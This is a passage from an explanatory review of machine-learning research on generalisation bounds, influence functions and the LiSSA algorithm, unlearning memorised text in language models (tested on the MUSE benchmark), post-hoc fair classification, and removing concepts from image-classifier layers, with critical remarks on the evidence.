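where $M$ is the largest possible loss. When $\gamma$ is around $1/n$, this shrinks like $\log n / n$. For 10,000 examples that is about 0.0009, against 0.01 for $1/\sqrt{n}$.

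The main application is to losses that are strongly convex and Lipschitz, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than a fixed rate and their slope never exceeds a fixed limit. Such losses automatically satisfy the Bernstein condition, and minimising them is stable enough for the result to apply. In 2009 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and three colleagues asked whether a high-probability rate of $1/n$ was possible for these losses. Researchers already knew that this rate held on average, and with high probability for some algorithms. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved the high-probability rate, up to a factor of $\log n$, for any method that minimises the training loss. The $\log n$ comes from the 2020 inequality, so the 2026 improvement should remove it and fully answer the 2009 question.

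None of this applies directly to a large network. A network's loss is not shaped like a single bowl, and Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy acknowledge that their assumptions are rather restrictive even in simpler settings. The bounds also assume that the loss has an upper limit, which a language model's loss does not have.

Memorisation is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a model has memorised a phone number from one document and gives each digit a probability of 0.99. Without that document, it might give each digit a probability of 0.1, which would raise its loss per digit from 0.01 to 2.3. Uniform stability is a worst-case guarantee, so one such document is enough to make $\gamma$ large, even if the other documents matter little.

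Many networks also fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the training loss a poor estimate of the loss on new data. Bousquet and colleagues suggest measuring the loss on each example with a model trained without that example, but say more work is needed to prove that realistic networks are stable in this sense. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy give a second bound that improves when the training loss is small, but they warn that fitting the data more closely can make an algorithm less stable.

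### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate how much a given training example affects a given output, with no guarantee about other examples or outputs. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to machine learning in 2017.

Give a training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$, where $L$ is the average loss. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is zero:

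$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z;\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If $f$ is the log-probability of some output, the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on it:

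$$\mathcal{I} = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*).$$

Giving an example extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss moves the model's parameters against that example's gradient, and they move further in directions where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. The example's influence is large if this movement changes the model's output. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

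### Do the estimates fail in deep networks?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neither is usually true of a neural network. To test how much this matters, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the existing weights, and compared the actual change in the loss on a test example with the estimate.

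On Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a small network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay it fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million. On a set of small colour photographs, however, several deep networks did better without weight decay.

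On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was itself an unreliable measure here. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) based their reply, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, on this weakness. They traced the mismatch to five causes. Three concern the comparison: retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum, the usual calculation includes a damping term that keeps the weights near their old values, and the original training was often unfinished. The other two are real errors, which come from treating the effect as linear and solving the equations approximately. For most networks, these errors were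 at least ten times smaller than the differences due to the first three causes.

They concluded that influence functions give a good estimate of something other than retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, and it comes from minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(h(x_i;\theta),\, h(x_i;\theta^*)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2.$$

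Here $h$ denotes the model's logits, and $D$ measures how far its predictions have moved from the original ones. For the loss that language models use, $D$ is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values. In effect, the model adjusts to one example while changing as little else as possible.

This is a good defence if the aim is to find mislabeled or unusually important examples. It is much less helpful for working out how a model would have turned out without a certain book in its training data, because that is a question about retraining, and Basu and colleagues' results still apply to it.

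The proximal version also calls for a better-behaved matrix. The Hessian of a network can have negative curvature, which makes its inverse meaningless for this purpose. The Gauss-Newton Hessian replaces it with

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i) - p_i p_i^\top\big) J_i,$$

where $J_i$ describes how the logits change with the weights and $p_i$ contains the model's predicted probabilities. Its curvature is never negative in any direction, and adding the damping $\lambda$ makes it invertible. Klochkov used the same matrix again in his work on unlearning.

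### LiSSA and its three settings

For a model with 7 billion weights, $G$ has about 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Koh and Liang instead used LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, which finds $u = (G + \lambda)^{-1} g$ for a gradient $g$ by repeated correction:

$$u_t = u_{t-1} - \eta\,\big[(\tilde{G}_t + \lambda)\,u_{t-1} - g\big].$$

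The algorithm starts with a guess $u$, multiplies it by the matrix, compares the result with $g$, and corrects the guess by a fraction of the difference. $\tilde{G}_t$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small random batch of data. Klochkov and Liu compute the product without building the matrix, by moving the weights slightly in the direction $u$ and then slightly the other way, and measuring how the logits change. Each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass.

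LiSSA had a poor reputation because its step size $\eta$, batch size and number of steps seemed to need compute-intensive trial and error. Klochkov and Liu showed how to set all three from $G$'s largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ (the largest curvature in any direction) and its trace (the total curvature over all directions). They estimate both by multiplying $G$ by random vectors.

- **Step size:** $\eta = 1/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda)$. Larger steps risk overshooting in the steepest direction.
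- **Batch size:** at least $C\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)/\lambda_{\max}$, with $C$ about 2. A small batch can be far steeper in some direction than the data as a whole, so a step that is safe on average overshoots on that batch.
- **Number of steps:** proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. More damping means fewer steps.

Klochkov and Liu's new contribution concerned the batch size. Koh and Liang's version could use a single example per step, but Klochkov and Liu construct a case in which the average over many runs converges to the right answer while the expected error of a single run grows without limit.

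For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-1, they estimated a trace of about 40,000 and a largest eigenvalue of about 1,600. The ratio is 25, and doubling it gives a batch of 50 tokens, far less than one ordinary document. With a damping of 5, they recommend a step size of 0.0005 and 1,000 steps, both slightly more conservative than their formulas require. Mistral, an open model of the same size, needs a batch of about 200 tokens because its curvature is spread over more directions.

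The batch rule depends on the assumption that different tokens in a text have mostly unrelated gradients. Klochkov and Liu checked a consequence of this assumption on two image networks and OPT-1.3B, but not on the larger language models.

### Checking the method

To check LiSSA's accuracy, they compared it with proximal retraining on the image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using 25 training images and 500 test images. For some training images, the two methods agreed closely. For others, both gave values too near zero to distinguish. For a third group, both gave large values that didn't match, perhaps because retraining had moved the model too far for the approximation to hold. This third result is the most worrying because large influences are the ones users of the method would want to know about.

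The paper also recommends a batch size of 5 for ResNet-50, although its formula gives about 87, and doesn't explain the difference. If 5 is not a misprint, the ResNet-50 half of the comparison used far too small a batch by that formula. The evidence on batch size comes from ResNet-18, where batches of 100 and 200 converged faster than batches of 10, even when ten runs of the latter were averaged.

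Most work on language models skips the matrix and multiplies the two gradients together. Klochkov and Liu asked what this leaves out. Apart from a constant factor, applying the inverse multiplies the part of the gradient in each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda_j + \lambda)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature in that direction and $\lambda$ is the damping. With a damping of 5, the steepest direction in OPT, which has curvature 780, keeps less than 1% of its weight, while a direction with curvature 0.5 keeps about 91%. Klochkov and Liu suggest that steep directions correspond to grammar and common words, and flat ones to specific content. Search engines similarly give rare words more weight than common ones.

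They tested the idea on OPT with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, all written by an LLM. The full calculation made the paraphrases stand out better than comparing gradients alone, which generally made unrelated sentences look more alike. This fits the suggestion, but each paraphrase also repeats names, dates or key terms from its original, so a method that only matched rare words might do just as well. The reported step size, 0.003, is more than twice the limit their theory sets for OPT. It may be another misprint, because a run with steps that large should have diverged.

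### Later work on influence

Klochkov and Liu recommend LiSSA mainly as a baseline for checking faster methods. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already applied the damped Gauss-Newton matrix to language models, but with simplifying assumptions about the matrix's structure that LiSSA does not need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal approach as a remedy for the poor performance of the original formula. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses proximal retraining as the reference for the influence of whole groups of examples.

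*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same matrix to weight the data used for steering a model's internal activity. It gives an explanation similar to Klochkov and Liu's, that correcting for curvature favours influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

The scores may not predict what happens when a developer changes the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies from 2022 to 2026 in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. Checking the scores by retraining can also take a lot of computing time. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, it took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

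A high score can also be misleading about why an example matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly verify that the top-scoring examples had the property under study. Those examples might instead share some other feature with the output, one that tends to occur alongside that property. The same doubt applies to the names and dates in Klochkov and Liu's paraphrases.

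Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They adjust a model towards and away from a text it has generated, then see which training examples' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods, but call attribution a fundamental open problem.

Different methods can give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company accused of relying on a copyrighted book could try several methods and publish only the result that gave the book a low score.

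## Removing bias, unwanted concepts and memorised text from a model

In the survey's copyright test, GPT-4 recited text from a book. A developer who wants to stop a model from doing this could retrain it without the book, but for a large model this can cost millions of dollars. Unlearning is cheaper because it adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen the text. Klochkov's 2025 paper proposes an unlearning method. Two earlier papers deal with related problems in smaller models, namely decisions that treat groups unequally and image classifiers that rely on a feature they should ignore.

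### Forgetting and retaining

Most unlearning methods start with a forget set, which holds the text to remove, and a retain set of other text. They minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The second is often the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original model's on the retain set, so it rises if unlearning changes those predictions.

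Klochkov acknowledges that assuming developers know exactly which texts to remove is already a strong assumption. To make the task easier, he replaces the retain set with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that developers can reuse for every request. A retain set has to match the topic of the forget set, so developers would otherwise need a new one each time.

### The mean teacher algorithm

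The usual approach compares the model with a fixed copy of the original. In the mean teacher algorithm, which Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola introduced in 2017 for training classifiers with few labels, the reference copy moves too. Leaving out momentum, each step makes two updates:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla\big[\alpha L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{t-1}) + D(\theta_{t-1}, \theta'_{t-1})\big],$$

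$$\theta'_t = (1 - \eta\kappa)\,\theta'_{t-1} + \eta\kappa\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $\theta'$ is the reference and $D$ is the penalty for moving away from the reference. The first update pushes the model gently towards forgetting, because $\alpha$ is small (0.05 in the news experiments). The second moves the reference towards the model, by at most 0.5% of the gap between them with Klochkov's settings. The model therefore stays close to its reference at every step, but over many steps both can move far from where they started.

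For a small gap, $D$ depends on the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ from the work on influence functions. The gap settles where the push to forget balances the pull of the penalty:

$$\theta - \theta' \approx -\alpha\,(G + \bar\lambda)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a damping term. This is the kind of product that LiSSA computes, and Klochkov's proof treats the updates as a slightly inaccurate run of that algorithm. Since the reference keeps moving along the gap, the model approximately follows natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by this inverse matrix. As with influence functions, the inverse shrinks movement in directions of high curvature, which here helps to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

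Klochkov's Theorem 3.1 bounds the distance between the two paths by a constant times $\alpha\log(1/\alpha)$. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are small enough, the total length of the steps is limited, the curvature matrix is positive in every direction, and the losses are smooth enough for the approximation above to hold. The theorem covers gradients computed on all the data at once, while the experiments used batches of 40 and clipped large gradients. It gives a reason to try the algorithm but does not guarantee how much the model forgets or how useful it remains.

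### A loss for memorised tokens

The path is also slow. With the news settings, each step is about 0.00025 of a full natural-gradient step. The choice of forgetting loss therefore matters, because some common losses have almost no gradient at the start.

The simplest loss to minimise is the log-likelihood, $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the memorised token. Its gradient on that token's logit is $1-p$, so it is small for the best-memorised tokens (0.01 at $p = 0.99$) and large for tokens the model has already forgotten (0.99 at $p = 0.01$). The loss also has no lower limit, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that minimising it produces gibberish even with a retain term.

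Klochkov's replacement, negative log-unlikelihood, is

$$\ell = -\log(1 - p).$$

Its gradient with respect to the same logit is $p$, which swaps the two values to 0.99 for the memorised token and 0.01 for the forgotten one. The loss also cannot fall below zero.

A popular alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), multiplies the log-likelihood gradient by a factor that shrinks as the text becomes less probable than it was originally. This fixes the problem late in training but not at the start, when the factor has not begun to shrink because the model is still identical to the original. Another alternative, the incompetent teacher, moves the model's predictions towards those of a smaller model that has not memorised the text.

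Klochkov tested all four losses with the mean teacher on news articles. Log-likelihood and NPO barely changed the model until he ran two passes with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. The incompetent-teacher loss had not reduced memorisation after 3,000 steps. Only negative log-unlikelihood worked without adjustments to the training setup.

### Results on MUSE

He tested the full method on MUSE, a 2024 benchmark by Weijia Shi and colleagues. For its news half, they finetuned Llama-2 7B on BBC articles published after the model's release, and randomly divided the articles into a forget set of 3.3 million tokens and a retain set. They trained a second model on the retain set alone as a reference for successful unlearning.

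Verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuations of 100 passages match the originals. One set of questions tests what the model knows about the forgotten articles, and another set, which MUSE uses to measure utility, tests what it knows about the retained articles. Privacy leakage measures how easily an outsider could detect the forget set's influence, and should be near zero. Klochkov added about 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

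| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy leakage | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | −99.8 | 40.0 |
| Trained without the forget set | 21.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 | – |
| AdamW, log-likelihood | 0.0 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 91.9 | 38.0 |
| AdamW, NPO | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 89.0 | 39.1 |
| AdamW, incompetent teacher | 21.3 | 64.4 | 52.7 | −99.5 | 40.5 |
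| AdamW, negative log-unlikelihood | 2.9 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 94.2 | 39.6 |
| Mean teacher, KL penalty | 14.8 | 58.2 | 52.7 | −38.8 | 39.0 |
| Mean teacher, quadratic penalty | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | −6.9 | 31.0 |
| Mean teacher, quadratic penalty, longer run | 8.5 | 24.8 | 51.3 | 25.0 | 19.5 |

Klochkov stopped most runs once verbatim recall fell to 21.8 or below. With the KL penalty, the mean teacher reached that level with little loss of utility or MMLU score, and with less privacy leakage than any AdamW version. But the model could still answer most of the questions about the forgotten articles.

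A verbatim score of zero isn't necessarily ideal. In one example, the NPO model continued a news story with a row of asterisks. A model that had never seen the article would have written something plausible, so the asterisks are a sign that someone removed something. The mean teacher's continuation was hardly better, since it kept repeating "nobody will be". Klochkov picked these examples for illustration.

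The quadratic penalty, which replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic approximation, seemed to do much better. In the longer run, the model's knowledge of the forgotten articles fell below that of the model that had never seen them, while its MUSE utility score stayed above 50. Shi and colleagues had found that such a drop always came with a nearly proportional loss of utility. However, the model's MMLU score fell from 40.0 to 19.5, below the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Klochkov concludes that MUSE's measures may not be enough to judge claims of knowledge removal.

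He then finetuned an unlearned model on general instruction data that was unlikely to contain the articles. Its knowledge of the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, so the facts had evidently remained in the weights. MMLU also rose, from 33.2 to 40.8. Verbatim recall rose only from 12.3 to 14.3, so the model did not regain much of the memorised wording. The paper labels this model as the one from the longer unlearning run, but its starting scores match the shorter run, so it isn't clear whether the model that scored 24.8 would recover as fully.

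Klochkov suggests that unlearning damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model still answered questions about the retained articles nearly as well as before.

On the books half of MUSE, where the forget set is four Harry Potter books, the KL version cut verbatim recall from 99.8 to 1.5 and kept a utility score of 59.1, compared with 66.9 for the original model and 37.2 for NPO. Klochkov says that neither mean teacher version did significant harm here, but the quadratic one lowered utility to 43.0. MMLU can't show much damage on this half, because the original model scored only 26.3, which is close to chance.

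Some of the improvement is due to the web pages, since Klochkov's AdamW baselines kept more utility than the versions Shi and colleagues had tested with the retain set. When he split the news task into four successive requests, both NPO and the mean teacher performed well.

### Does the text stay forgotten?

Other researchers share Klochkov's doubts about MUSE. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) draws no firm conclusions from the benchmark because its questions cover very little of the text models are supposed to forget. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) adds MMLU for the same reason as Klochkov, and its best method scores 26% on it, close to guessing. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, recommends judging utility by the tests a developer runs before releasing a model.

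Studies also often find that forgotten facts return. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), 75 finetuning steps on a small part of MUSE's forget set restored much of the information. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists studies that recovered knowledge with harmless data, the retain set and even a single finetuning step.

Asking a different question can sometimes recover information that a model was trained to forget. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods and found that unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, attribute this to training that lowers the probability of one answer but often shifts that probability to rewordings of it. ROUGE, the word-overlap score that MUSE uses, can then count a reworded fact as forgotten. Negative log-unlikelihood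 has no obvious protection against this shift, since it too lowers the probability of only the exact token. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that a model can often infer a missing fact from related ones, and proposes removing enough of those that the model can no longer do so.

Newer methods have better reported scores, but they aren't always tested on the measures that exposed the problem. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even better, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. On MUSE's news articles, one version scored 1.6 on forgotten knowledge and 54.9 on retained knowledge. Their main comparison doesn't include MMLU, where the damage in Klochkov's work appeared. The score of 1.6 is also suspiciously low, since a model that never saw the articles scores 33.1.

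*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests relearning. Its method resists relearning better than log-likelihood and NPO do, but not as well as retraining does. Yang Liu and Yuanshun Yao, who co-wrote the survey, have continued to work on unlearning. In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2026), they and Di, Zhu and colleagues reverse label smoothing, which normally makes models less confident, and report consistent gains over reversing the training gradient alone.

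### Adjusting a classifier's decisions

Unlearning requires a list of offending texts. An organisation whose classifier treats men and women differently may have no such list and may be unable to retrain the classifier. In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) reverse some of the classifier's decisions without retraining it. Chen and Klochkov contributed equally. The paper covers yes-or-no classifiers, not LLMs, so it doesn't directly address the stereotyping that the survey tests for.

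It covers three standard measures of unfairness between two groups:

- **Demographic parity:** the difference in how often each group gets a "yes".
- **Equal opportunity:** the same difference, but only among people for whom "yes" is correct.
- **Equalised odds:** the larger of two differences, one among people for whom "yes" is correct and one among those for whom it is wrong.

The aim is to keep the chosen measure below a limit while losing as little accuracy as possible. Reversing a decision costs little accuracy if the classifier was unsure of it, and does most for fairness if the person probably belongs to the group that the decision favours. The bias score is the ratio of these two quantities. For demographic parity it is

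$$s(x) = \frac{(2\hat{y} - 1)\left[\dfrac{p(A=0 \mid x)}{p(A=0)} - \dfrac{p(A=1 \mid x)}{p(A=1)}\right]}{2\,p(\hat{y} \mid x) - 1},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original decision (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and $A$ is the person's group.

Suppose the groups are equally large and group 0 gets too many acceptances. The classifier accepts an applicant with 60% confidence, and the applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to group 0. The numerator is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and the denominator is 0.2, so the score is 6. If the classifier accepts a second applicant with 90% confidence and the same group probabilities, the score is 1.5. With a threshold of 3, the rule rejects the first applicant and still accepts the second. It also accepts an applicant who probably belongs to group 1 and whom the classifier narrowly rejected, because that applicant's score is also 6.

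Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule is more accurate within the same limit if the probabilities are exactly right and the scores vary continuously. Equal opportunity also needs one score and one threshold. Equalised odds needs two scores, and the rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of them exceeds 1.

A developer has to estimate the probabilities from examples labelled with each person's group, and choose the threshold using a separate labelled set. People don't have to state their group when the system makes a decision about them, but the system still estimates it, which may not satisfy someone who withheld it for privacy.

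The clearest results are on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs. When a network predicted whether a face had a "big nose", the equalised-odds gap between men and women was 44.9 percentage points. The strictest setting cut it to 1.7 and lowered accuracy only from 84.1% to 83.2%. However, that setting aimed for a gap of 1 point, and the gap on new photographs was larger than that in all six CelebA tasks. On COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 people used to predict reoffending, accuracy fell much further and the fairness targets carried over poorly to new data. Chen and colleagues blame the small sample.

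*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version on a replica of a college's system for spotting students at risk of not finishing. It required equal opportunity to within 5 points across gender categories. The method met this requirement by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who would not succeed, the share wrongly marked as on track rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men, and advisers would never have contacted the students marked this way.

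The men's and women's rates were already within 5 points of each other. The likely cause was a third category of 42 students whose gender was unknown and whose rate was far lower. The adapted version also guessed each student's group from the risk score alone, while the original can use everything in the record. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original method, but it shows that equal opportunity can improve while the service gets worse for both men and women. For domestic and international students, the same limit could be met only by predicting failure for everyone.

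### Removing a concept from a network's layers

Changing a network's decisions does not change its internal workings. In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov and colleagues tried to train image classifiers whose layers contain no trace of a chosen concept, such as gender or a striped background.

The method needs a concept dataset, a set of examples with the concept and a set without it. At a given layer, a simple linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by giving each of the layer's outputs a weight. If the layer holds no information about the concept, the best weights are all zero. Training therefore minimises

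$$L_{\text{task}}(W) + \gamma \sum_k \|v_k^*(W)\|^2,$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights and $v_k^*$ for the best concept classifier at layer $k$. The classifier changes whenever the network does, so the gradient has to take account of both. The network could also cheat by making a layer's outputs larger, which would allow smaller weights in the concept classifier, and Klochkov and colleagues prevent this by normalising the outputs.

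Earlier methods usually policed only the last layer before the answer. To see whether this was enough, Klochkov and colleagues added stripes to images of handwritten digits, with an angle that gave away the digit, and tested the networks on plain digits. One network scored 84% with the penalty on that layer alone and about 98% when they added its widest middle layer. They recommend penalising most layers that come just before a sharp narrowing. In a 14-layer network, the listed combinations with at least four such layers scored 86% to 96%, and the worst combination scored 20%. (The table's column headings appear to be swapped.)

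The concept examples do not have to resemble the task. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points when the examples were striped and plain letters instead of digits, even though the network was never trained on plain digits.

The main benchmarks measure accuracy on the group that a classifier gets wrong most often. Unlike Group DRO, ordinary training and Just Train Twice need no group labels in training. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

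| Task and misleading feature | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Deep Concept Removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair; gender | 79.7 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| Type of bird; background | 85.5 | 86.0 | 68.2 | 87.1 |
| Digits; colour | 0.2 | 71.5 | 57.4 | 72.7 |
| Digits; stripes | 93.0 | 91.1 | 96.5 | 96.0 |

The method did well on gender and stripes but much worse than ordinary training on birds. Its results on coloured digits varied widely between runs. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as colour are harder to remove than high-level ones, which fits these four tasks but is far from established. The comparison isn't quite equal, because their method had the extra concept data. It also used group labels to select the final model.

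In another experiment, a network learned to distinguish photographs of professors from those of primary school teachers. After concept removal, linear classifiers could predict gender from the last layer no better than chance, but could still detect glasses and youth almost as well as before. However, the training had targeted linear classifiers, and a more complex one might still have found gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) had already shown that a related method could leave part of a concept in place even at its most effective setting.

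Klochkov and colleagues tested only image networks and left language for later work. They also say the method is slow to train and scales poorly to bigger models, which is a serious obstacle to using it on an LLM.
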